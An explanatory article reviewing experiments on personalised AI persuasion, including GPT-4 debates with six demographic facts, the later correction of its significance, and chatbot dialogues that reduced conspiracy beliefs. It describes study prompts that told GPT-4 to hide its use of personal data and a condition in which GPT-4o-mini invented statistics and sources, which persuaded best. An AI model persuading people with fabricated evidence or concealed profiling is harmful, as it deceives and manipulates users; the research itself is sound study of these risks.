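# How persuasive AI becomes in conversation when it knows something about the person

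## What it means for a chatbot to tailor a conversation to one person

Personalised persuasion means tailoring an attempt to change someone's mind to that particular person. Salespeople and canvassers do this by adjusting what they say as they talk to someone. Advertisers and political campaigns also do it, without meeting the person. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) divides their work into two steps, finding out the target's psychological profile and then writing a message that suits it. Software that predicts personality from Facebook likes or card spending had already made the first step cheap, but the second still needed a human writer until the arrival of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. LLMs learn the patterns of language from vast amounts of text and can write a new advertisement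 or argument for every reader at almost no cost.

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot lets the reader reply. Someone who explains why they disagree gives the model information that no marketing database contains. Researchers have therefore begun testing whether a model that tries to change people's minds in conversation does better when it knows something about them. The findings conflict. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about the people it was debating, while other large studies found that targeting added little to a strong generic prompt. Some of the conflict arises because studies measure different things under the same name.

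"Personal information" here means anything specific to the person that the model can use: demographics, stated beliefs and reasons, values, traits the model infers, or memory of earlier chats.

### How an experiment runs

In most of these experiments, researchers recruit people through an online platform such as Prolific, which pays them a small fee, and first ask their views on a question, often on a scale from 0 to 100. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this with 76,977 UK adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Each participant rated three statements about a political issue and then explained their view in a text box.

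Next, a computer randomly assigns each participant to one version of the conversation. This makes the groups alike, on average, in everything else that might matter, such as age, stubbornness or interest in politics. If the groups' opinions differ at the end by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from the conversations.

The versions usually differ in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. For example, in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT received a question about economics, the possible answers and the respondent's answer, with instructions to "persuade the respondent to adopt the consensus view held by academic economists". The model and the respondent each sent three messages, and then the respondent answered the same question again. This second answer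 is the only measurement of the effect, though some teams contact participants again weeks later to see how much of the change has lasted.

The conversations are short. Those that Hackenburg's team ran could last between two and ten turns, and averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

People's answers can change between the two surveys without any persuasion. They may reconsider the question or guess what the researchers hope to see. Many researchers therefore include a control conversation, in which the same kind of model chats about an unrelated subject, and subtract the change it produces from the change after the persuasive conversation.

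It also matters what the second survey asks. Some studies measure how much the person's opinion changed, and others have the person rate how persuasive the message was. *Sensed but Not Told* rightly treats these as separate outcomes, because a person can find an argument impressive without changing their opinion.

### Four routes for personal information

Researchers most often collect information about the person through a survey. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied relationship advice, not persuasion, but its procedure illustrates the method well. Participants spent a median of 26 minutes answering questions about their demographics, personality, life events and hobbies. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned the answers into a prose portrait, which the researchers pasted into the system prompt. For example, a score of four out of five on one item became "often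 stays on task". The debate experiment in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) also used a survey, but drew on only six facts about each opponent.

The second way to tailor a conversation is to have the participant write down what they believe and why, then give that text to the model before it starts to argue. Hackenburg's team did this in their first study by adding the person's starting score and written explanation to the prompt. The whole experiment in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) relied on this method.

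The model can also infer things about a person from what they write during the conversation. In one of the dialogues in *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models adapt their persuasion to the individual, a client mentions being a "lab tech". The persuading model takes this as a sign that the client thinks scientifically, and reframes the discussion to separate metaphor from reality. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) raises the possibility that a chatbot could also prompt people to reveal information useful for targeting them later.

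The fourth route, memory of earlier chats, is the closest to how people use commercial products. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that ChatGPT and Claude store memories about their users and draw on them in later answers. Akbulut and colleagues imitated this over five days. Each night they had a model summarise everything a participant had said so far, then put the summary into the next day's system prompt.

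The generic arm of an experiment is the group that talks to the same model with no personal information supplied in advance. In every experiment that uses conversation, the model can still infer things about these people from the messages they type, which complicates the comparison with the personalized arm.

### Trait matching and argument-level tailoring

A chatbot tailors a conversation when it uses what it knows about the person, which it can do in at least two ways. Trait matching means choosing or wording a message to fit a fixed attribute of the recipient, such as age, party or personality. Argument-level tailoring means answering the claims, evidence and doubts the person has stated.

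In an invented example, a 58-year-old nurse does not want this winter's flu vaccine because her hospital reported that 46 staff members caught flu last winter and that 36 of them had been vaccinated.

A model using trait matching works from her age and job. It might reply: "You have spent a career protecting people who could not protect themselves. You know what a bad winter does to a ward, and younger colleagues take their lead from you. The vaccine is one more way of looking after them." This may well please her, but it would suit almost any experienced nurse and does not address the report.

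A model that does argument-level tailoring responds to what the report says: "Suppose the hospital employs 1,000 people and 900 of them had the vaccine. Then 36 cases among those 900 is 4 percent, and 10 cases among the other 100 is 10 percent. Most of the people who fell ill had been vaccinated because most of the staff had, but vaccinated staff still caught flu less than half as often." That reply would work just as well on a 25-year-old electrician who had read the same report, but it would be useless to a 58-year-old nurse whose real objection was a fear of needles.

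Trait matching can only help if different kinds of people respond differently to the same message, and Salvi and colleagues note that earlier research disputes this. Argument-level tailoring can only work if people hold their view at least partly for the reasons they give, and become less sure of it when someone answers those reasons well. Costello and colleagues add that believers in the same theory often rely on different evidence, so a standard rebuttal may not address what convinced a given person.

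Real conversations mix tailoring to a person's traits with responding to what they say. In another *Ψ-Bench* dialogue, the client complains that protest "blocks traffic and bothers my friends". The model infers that the client is a practical sort of person, which is a judgement about a trait. It then switches from abstract principles to the concrete effects of protest, which is closer to answering the complaint. Experiments can separate the two only by controlling what goes into the prompt.

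### Trait matching in written messages

Most of what researchers know about trait matching comes from studies of one-way messages, which the reader cannot answer. Matz and colleagues ran four studies, comprising seven sub-studies, with 1,788 people in all. They kept their instructions to ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 deliberately crude. One read "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic", and another asked for an ad for someone "reserved and quiet". In the first study, 120 participants placed themselves on a scale between the two ads and then took a personality test. More extraverted participants leaned more towards the extraverted ad. The same pattern held for openness to experience and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. Across all the studies, the team ran 33 such tests. The results were in the expected direction in 30 and statistically significant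 in 20.

The study used a scale that runs from one tailored ad to its opposite, and people preferred the matched ad to the mismatched one. The study didn't include an ordinary ad, so we can't tell whether a matched ad is more persuasive than an ordinary one. The researchers acknowledge in their limitations that the effect could come from matched messages persuading more or from mismatched ones persuading less.

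Only the fourth study included generic ads. The team invited back earlier participants whose personality scores they already had, found the trait on which each of 297 people was furthest from average, and had ChatGPT write ads for that trait. For a weekend in Rome, people who first saw the personalised ad rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than others rated the generic one, and said they would spend $117 more on the trip. For Nike sneakers, the differences were small and could have been chance. So the evidence for a gain over generic text rests on one product out of two, and on what people said they would pay. The team also tried giving ChatGPT several traits at once, but dropped the idea because it wrote one sentence per trait, in order.

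A tailored message can also be more or less persuasive for reasons unrelated to how well it matches the person. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, had GPT-4 write messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination for people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. Of the four combinations of trait and topic, only conscientiousness and flu vaccination produced a matching effect, with conscientious people more drawn than others to the message written for conscientious people. Participants as a whole preferred the flu message written for people low in openness, whatever their own traits. The smartwatch messages differed in content as well as style. One described health data and payments, while the other called the watch "a timepiece of art". When the researchers fixed the product's core features in the prompt and let only the style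 vary, matching effects appeared across several traits and topics.

The first large test of tailored political messages found that tailoring them to demographics did not make them more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) restate this finding of theirs in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, but warn against reading too much into it because they had tried only one model and one way of prompting it.

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) compared appeals for cancer charities in two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans. They sorted participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Everyone read six short posts, some written by people and some by OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and could donate part of a ten-cent bonus. Some posts were tailored to the reader's group, some were generic, and the rest were falsely personalised, or tailored to someone with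 the opposite profile. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would read an appeal meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman.

In the second experiment, readers rated the GPT-4.5 posts for persuasiveness on a seven-point scale. The personalised posts averaged 4.93, the generic posts 4.94 and the falsely personalised posts 4.55. The 0.38-point gap between the personalised and falsely personalised posts is entirely a penalty for getting the reader wrong, though without the generic posts it would have looked like a gain from personalisation. The lower score for the falsely personalised posts also rules out the possibility that the personalised and generic posts tied because readers never noticed the tailoring.

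The results for donations were less clear. In the second experiment, participants donated 13.7 percent of the bonus after reading personalised posts and 11.1 percent after generic ones, but those figures combine posts by human and AI authors. For GPT-4.5 posts alone, the gain from personalisation narrowly missed statistical significance. In the first experiment, personalisation produced no gain for either human or AI authors.

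### Three comparisons, and the units they come in

The same confusion occurs in conversations, where it matters more. Suppose an experiment measures opinion from 0 to 100 in four groups. People who chat with an AI about gardening move 1 point towards the position the persuaders defend. People who argue with a human move 6 points, those who argue with a generic chatbot move 9, and those who argue with a chatbot that has read their survey answers move 10. One could truthfully report that an AI with personal data shifted opinion 9 points more than an ordinary chat did, or 4 points more than human persuaders did. But the personal data added only 1 point, the difference between the two chatbot groups.

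The first of those figures compares AI with no persuasion, the second compares AI with a human, and only the last compares an AI that has personal information with the same AI without it. These comparisons are easily confused in published work. Caffier and colleagues cite a 2024 preprint by White and colleagues in which personalised chatbot conversations raised donations more than non-personalised conversations on an unrelated subject. Because the conversations differed in both subject and personalisation, the effect of one can't be separated from the effect of the other. Some experiments have no unpersonalised group for comparison. *Personalized to Persuade* describes a series of experiments on political persuasion in which only the fourth added people who received unpersonalised answers.

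To isolate the effect of personal information, a study has to keep the chatbot's instructions the same in both groups and change only the information. Akbulut and colleagues found that on the first day, before there were any memories, their memory group was less inclined to take the model's advice than the control group. The researchers suspect this was because the memory group's system prompt already contained instructions on how to personalise, which the control prompt lacked.

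How large an effect looks also depends on its unit. A percentage point (pp) is one point on a 0 to 100 scale, so someone who goes from 40 to 50 has moved 10 pp. Percentage points are easy to confuse with percentages. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model simply to be persuasive moved people 8.34 pp more than the control group, while telling it to pack in facts and evidence moved them 10.60 pp more. The second instruction was 27 percent more persuasive, a difference of 2.26 pp.

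Odds ratios are harder to read. Odds are the number of people for whom something happened divided by the number for whom it did not. If 20 people out of 100 change their minds in one group, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 30 out of 100 do so in another, the odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of about 1.7, where 1 would mean no difference. That is an increase of about 70 percent in the odds, although only 10 more people in every hundred changed their minds. The same odds ratio can also mean a much smaller difference. If only 2 people in 100 had changed their minds in the first group, it would mean between 3 and 4 in the second. Salvi and colleagues report the best-known figure in this field, an 81.2 percent increase for GPT-4 with personal information. This is an increase in odds, and it compares the model with human debaters who had no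 such information.

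## A live debate in which GPT-4 knew six facts about its opponent

The 81.2 percent figure comes from online debates that Salvi and colleagues ran between December 2023 and April 2024. They published the results in *Nature Human Behaviour* in May 2025. The 900 participants, all Americans recruited through Prolific, debated each other or GPT-4 on subjects such as school uniforms and the death penalty. In half of the debates, one debater could see six facts about the other.

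The figure compares GPT-4 with humans, though people often cite it as the measure of what personal information adds. The experiment also compared GPT-4 with and without the six facts. The researchers originally reported a statistically significant difference, but in September 2026 they announced that this result came from a calculation error.

### How the debates worked

Each participant first filled out a short survey on their gender, age, ethnicity, education level, employment status and political affiliation. Every five minutes, the website randomly assigned an opponent, a topic and a side to everyone who had finished the survey. The opponent was either a person or GPT-4, and either could or could not see the participant's answers. The team held 150 debates under each of these four conditions.

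Participants had a minute to rate their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before they learned which side they would argue. They then spent four minutes writing an opening argument, three on a rebuttal and three on a conclusion. Finally, they rated their agreement again and guessed whether they had been debating a person or an AI.

The team scored each change of opinion by whether it went towards the opponent's side. For example, someone told to defend school uniforms whose opinion went from 4 to 3 had moved one step towards the opponent. The website assigned sides regardless of people's opinions, so the opponent sometimes argued for what the participant already believed. Some of the measured "persuasion" therefore consists of making people surer of their own view.

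To choose the topics, the researchers wrote 60 propositions and had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another site for paid online tasks, rate them. They dropped the 10 on which opinion was most one-sided and the 20 that seemed hardest to debate. They sorted the remaining 30 into three groups of 10 by strength of opinion, meaning how far the ratings were, on average, from the neutral midpoint.

### What GPT-4 was told

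*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, a 2024 preprint by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, includes the full prompts. In the generic arm, the prompt gave GPT-4 the topic and the side to argue, and asked for an opening argument of one or two sentences. For the rebuttal, GPT-4 received the participant's opening argument and was told to address its main points. For the conclusion, it received the participant's rebuttal.

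In the personalised arm, GPT-4 received the same prompts plus one paragraph listing its opponent's six attributes, with "important!" next to political orientation. The paragraph instructed GPT-4 to "astutely use this information to craft arguments that are more likely to persuade", but never to mention the attributes or reveal that it had been given them.

GPT-4 answered the participant's arguments in both arms, and the personalised arm added trait matching. But participants did not necessarily believe the arguments they made. Someone who dislikes school uniforms but has to defend them will give reasons that never convinced them, and rebutting those reasons may not change what they think. The debate format is therefore a poor test of tailoring replies to a person's arguments, and it may make trait matching look more effective by comparison.

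The prompts are also flawed because only the extra paragraph told GPT-4 to persuade its opponent, while the generic prompt asked it to argue a side. Any difference between the two arms could come from the six facts, the instruction to persuade, or both.

### The results

Higher scores on the five-point scale meant more agreement with the opponent's side. The researchers measured persuasion by the odds that a participant finished above a given point on the scale rather than at or below it. Their statistical model adjusted for each person's starting position and assumed that the type of opponent multiplied these odds by the same factor at every point.

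| Comparison | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the six facts, against humans without them | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 |
| GPT-4 without the facts, against humans without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Humans with the facts, against humans without them | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 with the facts, against GPT-4 without them (corrected) | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% | 0.07 |

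The confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. P is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no true difference, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when P is below 0.05. Only the first row shows a significant difference by that standard.

In a simpler analysis, people who debated GPT-4 when it had the six facts about them ended 0.36 points closer to their opponent's side on the five-point scale than people who debated a human. That is about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

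### Where 64.4 percent comes from

Salvi and colleagues also report that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64.4 percent of the time, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive. This is another form of the 81.2 percent increase in odds, since odds 1.812 times as high give 1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644.

Suppose the only outcome is whether someone changes their mind, and human debaters change 20 minds in every 100. Their odds of changing a mind are 20 to 80, or 0.25. GPT-4's odds are 1.812 times that, or 0.453, which is about 31 minds in every 100. If we pair each person who debated a human with someone who debated GPT-4, only GPT-4's opponent changed their mind in about 25 of every 100 pairs, and only the human's opponent did in about 14. The other 61 pairs are ties, where both people changed their minds or neither did. Excluding ties, GPT-4 wins 25 pairs out of 39, or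 64 percent.

A different starting rate changes the number of ties but not the 64.4 percent. With five possible answers instead of two, the conversion is approximate and gives a slightly high figure.

Gizmodo wrongly reported that GPT-4 was "64.4% more persuasive" than human opponents. In the example, GPT-4 changed 31 minds and the humans changed 20, so GPT-4 changed 56 percent more. With the same odds ratio, if the humans had changed 60 minds, GPT-4 would have changed 73, only 22 percent more. The *Reason* magazine article *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating* comes closer with "about 64 percent of the time" but doesn't mention that this figure excludes ties. Counting ties, GPT-4 did better in only a quarter of the pairs in the example.

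Misreading the 81.2 percent figure has worse consequences. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as the gain from personalisation over "a persuader operating without personalization data", but does not mention that this persuader was human. Because of that figure, the researchers collected personal profiles and personalised the messages in all their AI conditions, so their experiment can't show whether personalisation helped.

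### What the six facts added

GPT-4's odds ratio against humans was 1.812 with the facts and 1.219 without them. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.487, a rough estimate that the facts raised GPT-4's odds by about 49 percent. By the conversion above, GPT-4 with the facts would beat GPT-4 without them in about 60 percent of untied pairs.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported P = 0.04 for this difference in both the preprint and the original article, and concluded that GPT-4 with personal information strongly outperformed GPT-4 without it. In *Author Correction* (2026), they reran the analysis with the correct reference group and got P = 0.07. They write that they "cannot conclusively establish" from this comparison that personalisation gave GPT-4 an extra advantage, and attribute this to the small number of people in each condition.

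The rise in the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07 does not mean there was no effect. The best estimate is still a 49 percent increase in the odds, which would matter a good deal if real, but the confidence interval runs from a slight decrease to more than double the odds. With 150 people in each arm, the experiment was too small to show whether the six facts were useless or extremely valuable.

The corrected article still concludes that GPT-4 uses personal information more effectively than humans do. That conclusion is based on comparing a 49 percent gain for GPT-4 with a 16 percent loss for humans, and either figure could be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that the contest was also uneven, since a human debater had to read the profile, think of a way to use it and type an argument in the same four minutes that other debaters had for the argument alone.

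The correction also removes an apparent conflict with Hackenburg and Margetts's *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), the test in which tailoring did not improve one-way political messages. One explanation they offer is that the best case for a policy may be the same for nearly everyone. The corrected debate result is too uncertain to show that personal information starts to help once the model can hold a conversation, as the original result (P = 0.04) seemed to. The 77,000-person study by Hackenburg's team did use conversations, and it found only small gains from personalisation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cautions, however, that studies of personalisation may disagree partly because they define it differently.

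### How the facts might have worked

The team analyzed the debates with LIWC-22, a program that counts types of words, such as pronouns and emotional terms, and scores texts for qualities such as analytical thinking. GPT-4 wrote more analytically than the human debaters, and its texts were shorter and harder to read. But its texts looked almost the same with and without the personal information, so it is hard to tell from them why the six facts helped, if they did.

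The researchers guess that the facts changed which issues GPT-4 raised but not its style. They published some complete debates as examples, and Reason describes two in which GPT-4 argued that the government should give every citizen a basic income. It told a middle-aged white male Republican that the payments would boost economic growth and leave people free to invest in skills and businesses. It told a middle-aged Black female Democrat that basic income was a safety net that would promote economic justice and individual freedom.

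This is trait matching by choice of argument, and a program that counts pronouns and emotional words would probably miss it. But the team chose these debates to show personalisation working well, so we can't tell from them how often GPT-4 did this or whether it changed anyone's mind. The full set of debates is public, and someone could check whether GPT-4 consistently gave Republicans and Democrats different arguments for the same proposition. In any case, the correction makes the puzzle less pressing, because we would expect near-identical texts if the facts made little difference.

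Another possibility is that people respond differently to an AI. Participants who debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI about three times out of four. Those who thought their opponent was an AI also moved further towards its side, perhaps because losing an argument to a machine hurts less, or because a good argument made them suspect a machine. Accounting for these guesses lowered the advantage of personalised GPT-4 over humans only from 81.2 to 70.2 percent. A different response to AI wouldn't explain a gap between the two GPT-4 arms anyway, since participants in both faced the same model.

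### Opinions that hardened

In three of the four kinds of debate, participants on average moved away from their opponent's side. According to the preprint, those who debated another human moved 0.22 of a step away. Only those who debated personalised GPT-4 moved closer, by 0.14 of a step.

Those two numbers add up to the 0.36-step advantage, and more than half of it comes from people moving further away from their human opponents' side. The movement towards GPT-4's side is small enough to be chance. The preprint reports a standard deviation of 1.18 for that movement, so with 150 people the margin of error is about 0.19 either way. We can say that personalised GPT-4 did better than human debaters, but not that it moved people towards its side on average.

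The researchers suspect that the format caused much of the hardening. Participants wrote their own opening argument before they read their opponent's, and people tend to become more convinced of a position after arguing for it. The experiment could not measure the size of this effect because it had no control conversation and no group that wrote arguments without receiving a reply.

### Strongly held opinions

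On the ten topics in the high-strength group, the advantage of personalised GPT-4 over humans was no longer significant (+64.2 percent, P = 0.14). There are three reasons to doubt that this means personalised AI fails where people have firm opinions.

The estimate fell only from 81 to 64 percent, while the sample shrank to 50 debates of each kind. The interval runs from −14.7 to +216.1 percent. The result also depends on the analysis, since the advantage was significant in all three groups of topics when Salvi and colleagues left out the human debaters who saw personal information, as they had originally planned.

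The labels are also doubtful. The low-strength group includes abortion and the death penalty, while the high-strength group includes school uniforms and the value of arts education. Only 20 people rated each topic, and according to the preprint, the groups matched very poorly with how strongly the debaters felt.

### How far the result carries

Many of the human debaters were defending positions they did not hold, which could have made them easy to beat. Salvi and colleagues tested this by looking only at opponents who believed what they were arguing. Personalised GPT-4 still beat them by 122.8 percent, although with so few debates left the interval runs from 6.2 to 367.3 percent. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about weak opponents, but it doesn't address the fact that the people being persuaded were also often defending positions they did not hold.

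The limit of one or two sentences probably held GPT-4 back, which would help explain why generic GPT-4 did about as well as ordinary people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against people, including world-champion debaters. The AI averaged 294 words per reply and moved opinions 4.1 pp more than elite debaters who had trained against it. This advantage disappeared when the AI had to write about 50 words at human speed.

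The limit's effect on the value of personal information is less clear. Knowing someone's politics might help a model choose the right argument when it has room for only one. With 300 words, it can make several arguments and let the reader find the one that appeals, so the six facts might be less useful in an ordinary chatbot conversation than in this debate.

The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept. Real online arguments don't have timed rounds, and people often know something about who they are talking to. The participants were paid volunteers who knew they were in a study. The model, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, is now very old, and the team suggested that others repeat the debates with newer ones.

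### Adding personality traits and invented statistics

Salvi and colleagues predicted that richer information, such as personality traits, would probably have stronger effects. Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. They asked participants for their age, gender, profession, education and the country where they had spent the most time, and gave them a ten-question personality test.

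The format was closer to a real disagreement because participants defended their own opinion, unless they were neutral. They wrote first in every round, and the model could reply with about 200 words. The debates covered topics on which people are less likely to have made up their minds, such as space tourism and the import of prescription drugs.

Each of the 33 participants had four debates and read two ready-made arguments, in random order. In the simple debate, GPT-4o-mini was told only to change the person's opinion. In the personalised debate, it also received the person's demographics and personality scores. In the statistics debate, it was allowed to invent figures and sources. The mixed debate used three copies of the model, which exchanged private messages before each reply. One suggested how to approach the person, another made up statistics to suit, and the third wrote the reply.

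| What participants did | Average shift on a seven-point scale | Share who moved towards the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Simple debate | 0.78 | 42.7% |
| Personalised debate | 0.48 | 34.0% |
| Statistics debate | 0.82 | 43.5% |
| Mixed debate | 1.15 | 51.0% |
| Read an argument by a human | 0.83 | 32.1% |
| Read an argument by GPT-4o-mini | 0.72 | 45.9% |

The model was, if anything, less persuasive when it had personal information, but none of the gaps in the table is reliable. The margins of error are about 17 percentage points on each share and nearly half a step on each average. With 33 people, the experiment can't establish that personalisation makes the model less persuasive, but it also doesn't support the prediction that more information produces a larger effect.

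Timm and colleagues think that GPT-4o-mini made poor use of the personal information it was given. It devoted much of each reply to empathising and restating the person's opinion, which left less space for facts. It also received all of the person's traits at once, with no guidance about which mattered. Matz and colleagues had a similar problem with advertisements, in which ChatGPT gave each trait its own sentence.

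The simple debate was not a true generic arm either, because its prompt included the person's starting score and a short statement of their opinion. The comparison therefore shows what demographics and personality add when the model already has this information. They may add less in that case than when the model has no information about the person, as in the debates with GPT-4.

The mixed debate did best. The team thinks this is because invented statistics work when they address something the person cares about. In one of the statistics debates, the model used figures on what climate regulation would cost corporations to argue with someone who supported it, which was unlikely to work. It might have chosen a better argument if it had first taken the person into account. The team's explanation is plausible, but the mixed version also planned each reply in several steps. The team did not test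 planning without the personal information, and they acknowledge that their design can't separate the two effects.

### Later debates and the missing replication

Two later projects reuse parts of the debate design but do not test the effect of personal information. For *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 192 political debates between students and AI models, in various combinations. Observers who read excerpts rated all nine AI systems more persuasive than any of the 13 students. When formal rules decided who won the argument, the students were competitive with the AI systems. Nobody measured whether the debaters changed their minds.

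Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, came closer to repeating the original study. They had GPT-5 argue with 32 people about propositions from the original debates, always against the person's starting opinion, and it moved them significantly more than a control conversation did. In a condition labeled "personalized", participants chose a decision from their own lives to discuss. The team did not compare GPT-5 with and without facts about the person.

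They also reanalysed the original debates and found, as in their own data, that people changed their views less when their opponent relied more on authority and credibility. Neither logical nor emotional appeals had a clear effect in either dataset. Because nobody assigned these styles at random, the pattern may reflect the kinds of debate in which opponents resorted to authority.

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the personalisation test with a 2025 or 2026 model. If the true gain from the six facts is the 49 percent that Salvi and colleagues now report, their experiment had slightly less than an even chance of detecting it. Judging by the width of their confidence interval, a replication would need about 350 people in each AI arm, instead of 150, to raise that chance to 80 percent.

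## Conversations built on each believer's own reasons

Costello and colleagues studied beliefs that people already held, whereas many people in the debate experiment were defending positions they did not hold. Each participant named a conspiracy theory and explained what had convinced them of it. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, then tried to talk them out of it by answering those reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average and had not recovered two months later.

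*Science* published the study in September 2024. The team later found mistakes in how they had screened participants and put together their public data. In 2026 they released corrected files, in which the effect is still about 20 percent.

Psychologists often treat conspiracy theories as the standard example of beliefs that evidence can't shift. One popular explanation is that people hold them to satisfy a need, such as for certainty or for feeling special, and so have a motive to ignore whatever contradicts them. The team suspected that standard rebuttals fail for a simpler reason. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, so a standard rebuttal may be too shallow for them and may also not address the evidence that convinced them. An LLM can fix both problems at once, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which one mattered.

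### How a belief became a prompt

The team ran Study 1 in January 2024 and Study 2 in February and March, with Americans recruited through CloudResearch Connect, another paid-survey site. Participants described a theory they found compelling, then the evidence or events that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each participant's answers into one sentence, called the focal belief, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true).

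The team instructed the model to state the basic claim in its one-sentence summary, leave out the evidence and avoid calling it a conspiracy theory. In Study 2, 90.6 percent of participants said the summary captured their view. The team excluded the others, along with people who named no real conspiracy theory and people who rated theirs below 50. These exclusions came before any conversations, so they should not have made the groups differ.

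The computer assigned 60 percent of the remaining participants to a debunking dialogue, in which the model used evidence to argue against the focal belief. The system prompt contained the focal belief, the participant's rating, and an instruction to persuade the user that the theory "is not supported, based on their own reasoning". The participant's written explanation served as the opening message, as if they had just typed it to the chatbot, so the model's first reply responded to their reasons.

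In one published statement, a participant wrote that 9/11 was an inside job because "too many Americans benefited/profited from it" for it to be a coincidence. They added that they probably found whatever the broadcaster Alex Jones had said most compelling. The summary would keep only the claim, perhaps as "American leaders took part in the 9/11 attacks". If the participant rated that sentence 85, the model would receive the sentence, the rating and the remarks about profit and Alex Jones. To answer this person, it would have to explain why profiting from an event is poor evidence of having caused it.

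Another believer in the same theory might rely on the physics. In an interview carried by the Greek news site To Vima, Rand gave the example of people who cite the fact that jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel beams. The answer is that a steel structure can fail without melting, because steel loses roughly half its strength at about 1,100 degrees Fahrenheit. That answer would be useless to the first believer, whose reasons are different, even though both believers would give a high rating to almost the same statement of the theory.

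The dialogue had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The model had no length limit and often sent several hundred words, with headings and lists, whereas GPT-4 was limited to a sentence or two per turn in the debates.

The other 40 percent of participants had a control conversation about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. For the last topic, the team instructed the model to disagree with the participant. The team pooled the results from all three topics. They were similar, so merely arguing with a chatbot doesn't seem to make people less sure of a conspiracy theory.

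### Twenty percent is not twenty points

The sample sizes in this table come from the corrected data. The other figures and the results below come from the accepted version of the 2024 article, which predates the correction.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants after screening (corrected) | 748 | 1,346 |
| Average starting belief, debunking group | 83.6 | 80.7 |
| Fall after the debunking dialogue | 21.4% | 19.4% |
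| Fall after the control conversation | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Difference between the groups, in points (95% confidence interval) | 16.8 (13.8 to 19.7) | 12.3 (10.1 to 14.7) |

The 20 percent fall is relative to people's starting belief. In Study 1, the debunking group started at 83.6 on average and fell 21.4 percent, or 17.9 points, to about 66. The control group fell 0.9 points, so the dialogue accounts for a difference of 17.0 points, or 16.8 after adjusting for each person's starting belief. A 20 percent fall is more points for people who start higher, taking someone at 100 to 80 and someone at 55 to 44.

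The 20 percent fall is in average belief, not in the number of believers. The average was still 66, well on the believing side of the scale, so a typical participant left the conversation less sure of the theory but still leaning towards it. In Study 1, 27.4 percent of the debunking group ended below 50, compared with 2.4 percent of the control group.

The headline figure also leaves out the control group. Dividing the difference between the groups by the starting level of belief gives 20 percent in Study 1 but 15 percent in Study 2. Some later studies report this smaller kind of percentage, so their results aren't directly comparable with the headline figure.

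Participants rated an AI's paraphrase of their view just after writing about it at length, which might have distorted their ratings. Study 1 provided a way to check this, because everyone had rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories at the start. For 303 people, one of the 15 closely matched the theory they later described. Their ratings of that original statement fell 12.0 points more after the debunking dialogue than after a control conversation, so the effect doesn't depend on the paraphrase.

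A third run recruited people through Lucid, a supplier whose participants pay less attention to surveys. Belief fell by 11 points, which the team presents as a replication. But only 101 people took part, and all of them had the debunking dialogue, so there was no control group to compare them with.

### Two months later

The team contacted the participants in Study 1 again after 10 days and after two months. Both times, average belief in the focal theory was within a point of its level at the end of the conversation.

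Persistence matters partly because it suggests that the drop in belief is real. Someone who has just spent eight minutes with a chatbot that was plainly trying to change their mind might lower their rating to be agreeable, but they have much less reason to do that in a survey two months later.

About a third of the participants missed the second follow-up, at two months, and people who had returned to their old belief may have been more likely to drop out. The team recalculated the effect as if everyone missing had fully returned to their starting belief, and it was still 12.7 points. But the calculation counted only 14 percent of participants as missing, which is close to the dropout rate at 10 days and less than half the rate at two months, so it probably covers only the earlier follow-up.

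### Other theories, and what people would do

The dialogues also weakened beliefs they hadn't covered. Of the 15 well-known theories, the team looked at those a participant had believed at the start, excluding any that overlapped with the focal belief. Ratings of these theories fell by 9.4 points after the debunking dialogue and by 3.3 points after the control conversation.

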